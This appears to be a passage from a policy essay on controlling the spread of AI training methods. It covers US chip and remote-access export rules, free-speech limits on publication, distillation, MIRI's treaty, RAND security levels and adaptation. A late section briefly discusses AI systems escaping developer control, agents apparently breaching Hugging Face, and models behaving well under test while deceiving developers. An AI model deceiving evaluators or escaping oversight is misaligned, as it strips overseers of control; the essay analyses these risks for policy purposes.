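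An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists several ways in which BIS has tried to prevent evasion:

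- Sites that share work as a single pool count as one data centre.
- If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter counts as knowing that the use is forbidden.
- The control extends to a data centre that serves a non-Chinese customer if that customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later uses them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. A data centre that provides computing power only for systems that recommend products or content is exempt, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

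The threshold equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek's H800s calculate at about the same speed, and pre-training V3 took 2,664,000 chip-hours, so 750 of them would need $2{,}664{,}000 / 750 \approx 3{,}550$ hours, or about 148 days. The table applies the same speed to other runs. Its last two rows start with a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today and apply the rates at which compute requirements may fall.

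| Training run | FLOP | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | $3.3\times10^{24}$ | 5 months |
| One of today's largest runs | $10^{26}$ | 12 years |
| The same capability in three years, if requirements fall 3-fold a year | $3.7\times10^{24}$ | 5½ months |
| The same capability in three years, if requirements fall 6-fold a year | $4.6\times10^{23}$ | 3 weeks |

The rule therefore blocks a frontier run on rented chips in a single unlicensed data centre, but permits one like V3's. If methods keep improving and followers can learn them, a run within the same threshold will produce a much more capable model in three years. BIS can lower the threshold, though it is already low by the standards of the chip trade. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that much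 computing power as a small order, without a licence.

The legal basis is also open to doubt. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without a new statute.

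The rule still has a firmer legal basis than the June letter, since it mostly regulates what happens to chips, which are clearly items, and BIS has long restricted items according to their use. Its weakest part may be BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, for instance where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. BIS invites companies that broke the 2023 rule to report themselves. The *Toaster* article mocks this as a retroactive ban, since companies had understood renting chips to be legal. Comments on the new rule are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change it.

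### Free speech and publication

Congress or BIS could try to close the gap for publication, as BIS did for gun files. But the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, would limit what they could do. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards.

The best-known test of export controls on publication is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. The State Department, which then regulated encryption as a munition, told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system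 was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it gave officials broad discretion over what people could publish and did not ensure that a court would promptly review a refusal.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the courts never gave a final answer. That year, in *Junger v. Daley*, another federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the encryption rules were constitutional.

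A paper about a training method would be easier to defend as speech than Bernstein's encryption program, which the government argued was a working device as well as a statement of ideas. A paper that explains why a clipping limit of 0.28 works better than 0.2 is ordinary scientific writing. Training code would be harder to defend than a paper, and model weights would be harder still because nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers.

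The protection is not absolute. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* from printing its article on the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case only after a newspaper published similar information. A court might accept a narrow ban on publishing a method if the government could show that publication would lead directly to catastrophe. That would be hard to show for most training methods, because they are steps towards a general-purpose model. The danger also depends on what followers do with the method, whether they have the chips, and whether they would have found it anyway.

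The First Amendment restricts only the government, so OpenAI can forbid its staff to describe its methods, and it can voluntarily let officials review a paper before publication. Under Section 734.8, research that goes through such a review still counts as intended for publication if the researchers release it in line with the outcome. The government can also attach secrecy conditions to research it funds. An administration that wanted less publication would find it much easier to persuade a few large companies to publish less than to ban papers.

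### Legal responses to distillation

A developer that distills a model needs access to that model but not to its training method, so most export rules on technology don't stop it. If access is not an export, as BIS long advised, then putting the developer on the Entity List doesn't by itself bar an American company from selling it the model's answers. Z.ai was already on the list when American agencies accused it of distillation.

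Companies can enforce their own terms of use, usually by closing accounts, because suing a Chinese company over an American contract is slow and the damages are hard to collect. Trade-secret law is also limited, because it generally permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions from an honestly obtained copy. A company that used false identities to get around a ban would struggle to claim that it obtained the model's answers honestly, but it could still argue that answers sold to millions of customers are not secret.

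The US Treasury Secretary has threatened sanctions, and a bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 8283, would penalize distillation. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though a member could then introduce it again.

Sanctions could hurt a company that needs American banks, customers or suppliers, but they would do less to one that sells mainly in China and runs its models on Huawei's chips. Any penalty also requires proof of who did the copying, and the best evidence is in the developers' private records. A law would also have to distinguish covert campaigns from the routine use of model outputs in research. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers described the work openly in a paper, and many American academics do similar work.

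### China's controls on technology and travel

China controls know-how as well. Its government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, weeks after President Trump had ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added algorithms that recommend content to individual users, along with some speech technology. ByteDance would have needed Beijing's approval to sell TikTok's recommendation system, the most valuable part of the deal.

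Chinese officials have also tried to limit what AI staff can reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might disclose confidential information. The Information, an American technology publication, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. American law has no close equivalent. Its deemed-export rules can require a licence for a conversation, but they do not stop an engineer from travelling abroad.

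These measures have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing. DeepSeek described V4's architecture in detail in 2026, more than a year after the reports about passports. Perhaps the authorities value the prestige and influence that open-weight models bring, or consider the unpublished knowledge of a company's staff more important than its papers. They could still decide to restrict publication, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to stop them.

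DeepSeek's openness also limits what American secrecy can achieve. American export law cannot restrict a method that a Chinese company invents and publishes. An American ban on publishing would slow the spread of methods only where American developers were ahead and nobody abroad had published an equivalent.

### Chips compared with knowledge

Those who prefer to control chips point out that chips are physical objects. Few companies can make the best ones, exporters can count them, and a data centre that holds thousands is hard to hide. A ban can still work after some chips reach banned buyers, because each buyer needs its own and chips wear out or become obsolete. None of this is true of a training method, which one leak can make permanently available to everyone. Chip controls also don't restrict what people may say.

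There is some evidence that the controls have an effect. Moonshot reportedly expected the time between its major releases to at least double if it lost all its rented computing power abroad. The effect is hard to measure because American policy keeps changing. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules on certain chips for China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case licence review. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May BIS reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign branches still needed licences. In November, BIS tightened the rules on rented chips. A Chinese company planning a large training run has had good reason to find other suppliers.

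In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised against restricting American companies that rent computing power to Chinese ones. It was more worried about Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad, but thought the 2023 rule had already dealt with them. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers now makes that advice look too relaxed.

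A more lasting objection to chip controls is that scarcity encourages efficiency. DeepSeek had to train V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy earlier export rules. It responded by developing techniques that saved memory and arithmetic, which it then published. The controls may have produced some of the know-how that makes them less effective. It is impossible to say how much, since DeepSeek would have had commercial reasons to economise anyway.

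Chip controls and secrecy also affect different developers. An export rule aimed at China doesn't restrict a careless developer in France or the United States, and a limit of 750 chips doesn't restrict a small team that adapts a public base model on eight. Secrecy could slow both, as long as the method stays secret. The claim that chips are the better thing to control is probably right for Chinese companies' large pre-training runs, which need thousands of chips that the law can control, but probably wrong for cheap post-training methods. Once someone has published those methods, neither chip rules nor the deemed-export rule can do much about them, so their spread depends mainly on what developers decide to keep private.

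## Proposed responses: restrict research, secure it, or prepare for its spread

Export law does little to stop training methods from spreading, and people who worry about the spread disagree about what to do instead. Researchers at MIRI want governments to ban the research that produces better methods. Companies can also guard their own methods, and RAND has worked out what that would take. Others expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and would put most of the effort into defences against them.

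### A treaty against the research itself

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. It is meant to stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

The draft would regulate training runs by size. Anyone could train a model using less than $10^{22}$ FLOP. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer would need approval and would have to let inspectors monitor the run. Anything larger would be illegal. The ban on post-training starts lower, at $10^{23}$, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would have been illegal under these limits, since it took about three times the maximum. People could keep using existing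 models, but owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on compute alone would fail because methods keep improving. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so the clusters that inspectors must watch shrink at the same rate. The treaty's threshold would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored. Working as fast as DeepSeek's chips did on V3, those 16 chips would perform about $1.7\times10^{23}$ operations in a year, enough that the run would need approval. If methods improved 3-fold a year, then in under three years a year-long run on those chips would achieve as much as V3's pre-training did. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold, that point would come in about 15 months. Governments would eventually have to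 monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of improvement at the usual rate. With steady progress, governments would see their limits becoming too loose, but they might get no warning of a jump. An entirely different approach to AI might need very few chips from the start.

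The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on AI chips. A technical body would decide which projects to allow under supervision and which to ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or let anyone in their territory carry it out. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. RLHF would have been a hard case for the technical body, because it made models both better behaved and much more useful.

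Research is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work, and governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of illegal research.

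Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could still escape notice. This gap may be large. About half of the 36 pre-training innovations in Barnett's study were possible with eight H100s or fewer, and the treaty would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring.

The inspection rules are also weak, because a short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need the agreement of the whole governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Taken literally, this lets either country block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would also use its own intelligence services, but a treaty between rivals probably needs a firmer safeguard.

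Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign such a treaty now. It would end the United States' lead and delay some of AI's benefits. Inspectors from each country would see code and data from the other's larger training runs, so some methods might leak. Countries that refused to join would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

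### Guarding methods inside a company

A company can try to keep its methods secret without a treaty, but it has to guard against many kinds of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an algorithmic insight, from exploiting outdated software to seducing an employee. Six are not in RAND's earlier work on stolen weights. One of these is reading a screen over someone's shoulder, which is useless for copying a huge weights file but may be enough to learn a technique.

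RAND then describes five levels of security. Each includes the measures below it and should stop a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget (US dollars) | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | 1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | A professional working for several weeks | 10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
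| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or a disloyal employee | 1 million | No personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | 100 people working for a year with a state's support | 10 million | Rooms shielded against eavesdropping, strict travel rules, review of publications |
| 5 | 1,000 people working for years on a state's top priority | 1 billion | Isolated buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

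The main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing the know-how so that few people have all of it. At level 2, this is an informal habit. At level 3, the company defines each compartment, lists who may enter it and has them sign a separate confidentiality agreement. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job at the company can reach only one. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

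Keeping teams' work secret from each other is particularly awkward in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company's own AI tools can also undermine this secrecy, since a coding assistant that can read all the company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another.

Levels 1 and 2 cost little and resemble what many companies already do. Level 3 noticeably restricts daily work. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation operates, and might require government help and years of preparation. The specialists whom RAND consulted disagreed about whether this would be worthwhile, though both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive. Even for level 5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

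Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what it would take to protect a given insight from a given attacker, and leave the company to decide which insights are worth the cost of protecting. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. But a company making this choice will mainly consider its own losses. If a stolen method helped cause a catastrophe, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the company has too little reason to pay for the higher levels.

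Rivals may rediscover a technique on their own, so it makes little sense to spend years constructing a shielded building for a secret that will last only months. However, the building would also protect later secrets.

### Preparing for capabilities to spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues recommend it as a complement to controlling AI development. They think control becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

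Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a similar case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack power grids or release new diseases, and that some people would try, but she rejects the conclusion that only strict, lasting limits on access can prevent such attacks.

A government can find out who is training the most advanced models by watching a small number of huge computing clusters. But the cost of any fixed capability keeps falling, so a government that wants to stop anyone from getting AI help making smallpox has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Eventually the police would have to monitor everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

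Toner proposes using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. During that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power grid operators improve their security. Testing models for dangerous abilities lengthens the buffer by giving earlier warning, and delaying wide access lengthens it further. Toner supports limited delays, so her view is compatible with keeping a training method secret for a year or so, but not with relying on secrecy indefinitely.

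The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more critical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that a policy that depends on containing it could fail suddenly if someone leaked a model's weights. They also warn that restrictions would leave fewer models on the market, so a flaw in one could expose many products to attack. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as early-warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI.

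They also favour competition and open models, but accept that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions can delay a capability's spread by a few months at most. As an example of an alternative to restriction, they cite cybersecurity, where anyone has for years been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim such changes are painless, and they think AI puts schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

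They also argue that governments neglect resilience because it takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president.

### The five months after Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 put the adaptation buffer into practice. Trusted organisations could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that managed access of this kind can give defenders valuable time, but delays the benefits of new models for everyone else. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, also suggests that defenders could use the time before open models catch up, but points out that someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

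In early results, Mythos and other new models found more flaws, and found them faster, but Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that repairs did not speed up. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that many systems remain unpatched for months or years, and that the developers of widely used open-source software may not have access to models like Mythos.

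Some operators of vulnerable systems would therefore not have installed the repairs in the five months before Z.ai released an open-weight model that could reportedly build exploits as well as Mythos Preview. A longer delay would have helped them, which is a point in favour of secrecy. But only faster repairs would protect systems that go unpatched for years, because no realistic delay would be long enough.

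Biological attacks could be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because a new vaccine can't be downloaded like a software update. Scher and colleagues share Barnett and Scher's doubts about defending against biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can restrict the dangerous materials and equipment without controlling AI.

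### What preparation offers against loss of control

Toner says the argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. A careful developer can keep a dangerous model away from criminals while everyone else prepares for misuse, but if the model escapes the developer's own control, the disaster may happen before anyone has had time to prepare.

An interval could still help with later systems if the leader kept its own system under control and shared its methods. Some defences also work against both dangers. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, just as it would stop human hackers. But a system much more capable than those defending against it might use attacks they hadn't foreseen, such as the new methods of psychological manipulation that Scher and colleagues mention.

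Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled it. They also argue that organisations let a system make important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would fail early.

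That is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's concern about a system that behaves well in tests because it knows what its developers are looking for. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals. No one yet knows whether those examinations would catch a very capable system, so someone mainly worried about loss of control has little reason to rely on adaptation.

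### Secrecy and the concentration of power

If only a few companies or one government know how to build the strongest AI systems, they may gain economic and military power that nobody else can check. This could be catastrophic even if the systems did exactly what their owners wanted, because an owner might use them to make authoritarian rule permanent.

People on opposite sides of the debate worry about concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would concentrate the market. They consider concentrated power a serious risk of AI, though they doubt that it threatens humanity's survival. Scher and colleagues fear that perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence.

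Secrecy makes such power harder to notice. Another Lawfare article warns that rules about releasing models may miss some of the most serious risks, which could come from models that companies use internally. A company that kept both its methods and its best model to itself could gain a large advantage before the public knew the model existed.

One reply to the argument that publishing frontier training methods would spread power widely is that few organisations could afford to use them at full scale. Having a few strong developers might still be better than having one, but it would also bring the risks of a race.

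Showing secret methods to auditors or a regulator would also make it harder for a company to abuse its power, if the overseers are independent and can act on what they find. This would help much less if the government itself were seeking control.

Scher and colleagues answer that their treaty would prevent anyone from gaining the power of a superintelligence. But the treaty would also give two governments a veto over AI research in every member country, along with the means to track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. They suggest limiting the powers through narrow rules, transparency and control by several countries.

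Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such powers would keep growing, because new technologies would raise the same questions. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would restrict AI researchers' movement between countries.

The objection that secrecy could give a method's inventor lasting control applies most strongly to permanent secrecy. If rivals learn the method six months later, the inventor has little time to turn a technical lead into such control. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, six months might be enough.

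### What each response assumes

The three responses rely on different parts of the case against publication.

| Step in the argument | Treaty | Secrecy | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication lets others use a method | Accepts | Depends on it | Accepts |
| Followers would not soon get it another way | Not needed, because the treaty also bans rediscovery | Depends on it | Denies it, except for a short delay |
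| Some followers can afford it | Accepts, increasingly so as costs fall | Depends on it | Accepts, increasingly so as costs fall |
| Some followers take less care | Not needed, because careful developers could fail too | Strengthens the case | Accepts, and plans for misuse |
| More developers mean more total risk | Accepts, but considers even one too many | Depends on it | Accepts, but expects defences to limit the harm |

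Each response also depends on something that the five steps leave out. The treaty works only if rival governments can detect small research projects and act together against them. Secrecy helps only if the company's security holds and someone uses the extra time to reduce the danger. Adaptation requires effective defences that people can put in place before the capability spreads.

Secrecy and adaptation can work together, because a company can guard a method for a year while governments improve their defences. MIRI also hopes that its treaty would give the world time to make critical infrastructure more resilient. The main conflict is over open models, since Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders everywhere to have powerful AI, while under MIRI's treaty nobody could train a new model even as large as DeepSeek-V3.
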